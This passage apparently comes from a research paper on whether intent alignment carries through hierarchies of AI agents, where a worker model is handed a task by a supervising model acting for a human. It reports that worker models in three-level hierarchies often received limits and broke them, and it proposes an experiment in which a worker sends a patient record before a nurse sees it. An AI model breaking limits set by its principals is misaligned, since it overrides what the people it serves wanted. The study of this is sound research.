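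Runs in which the worker receives the limit and breaks it are weaker candidates for counterexamples to transitivity. If A passed on the limit and wanted the worker, B, to respect it, B either misunderstood A or wasn't trying to do what A wanted. In the second case, the link between A and B is misaligned, so the failure isn't evidence about transitivity. In at least 85% of the violations by the four models in three-level hierarchies, the worker may have received the limit and broken it.

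Good behaviour also has several possible explanations. Nano workers supervised by Sol in the one-level hierarchy usually respected limits that were missing from the handoff. They might have guessed what H wanted, or their training might have made them cautious. Sol might also have asked only for a draft, in which case a worker that served Sol alone would have had no reason to send anything.

Existing proposals for better benchmarks wouldn't settle whether intent alignment is transitive. Surapani and colleagues consider tests of authorisation underdeveloped and list nine properties that a good test should measure, including whether a system keeps track of the original principal at each handoff. All nine concern permissions, records and performance rather than what an agent is trying to do.

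A more direct experiment would give a worker both H's request and a handoff that contradicts it. Suppose H wants a nurse to see the record first, but A's message says to send it now. Researchers could tell some workers that A made a mistake and would want to know, and tell others that A doesn't care what H wants. A worker that waits for the nurse only in the first case is serving H because A does. One that waits in both cases has its own reason to respect H's wishes, and one that sends the record in both cases is following A's words regardless of what A or H intends.
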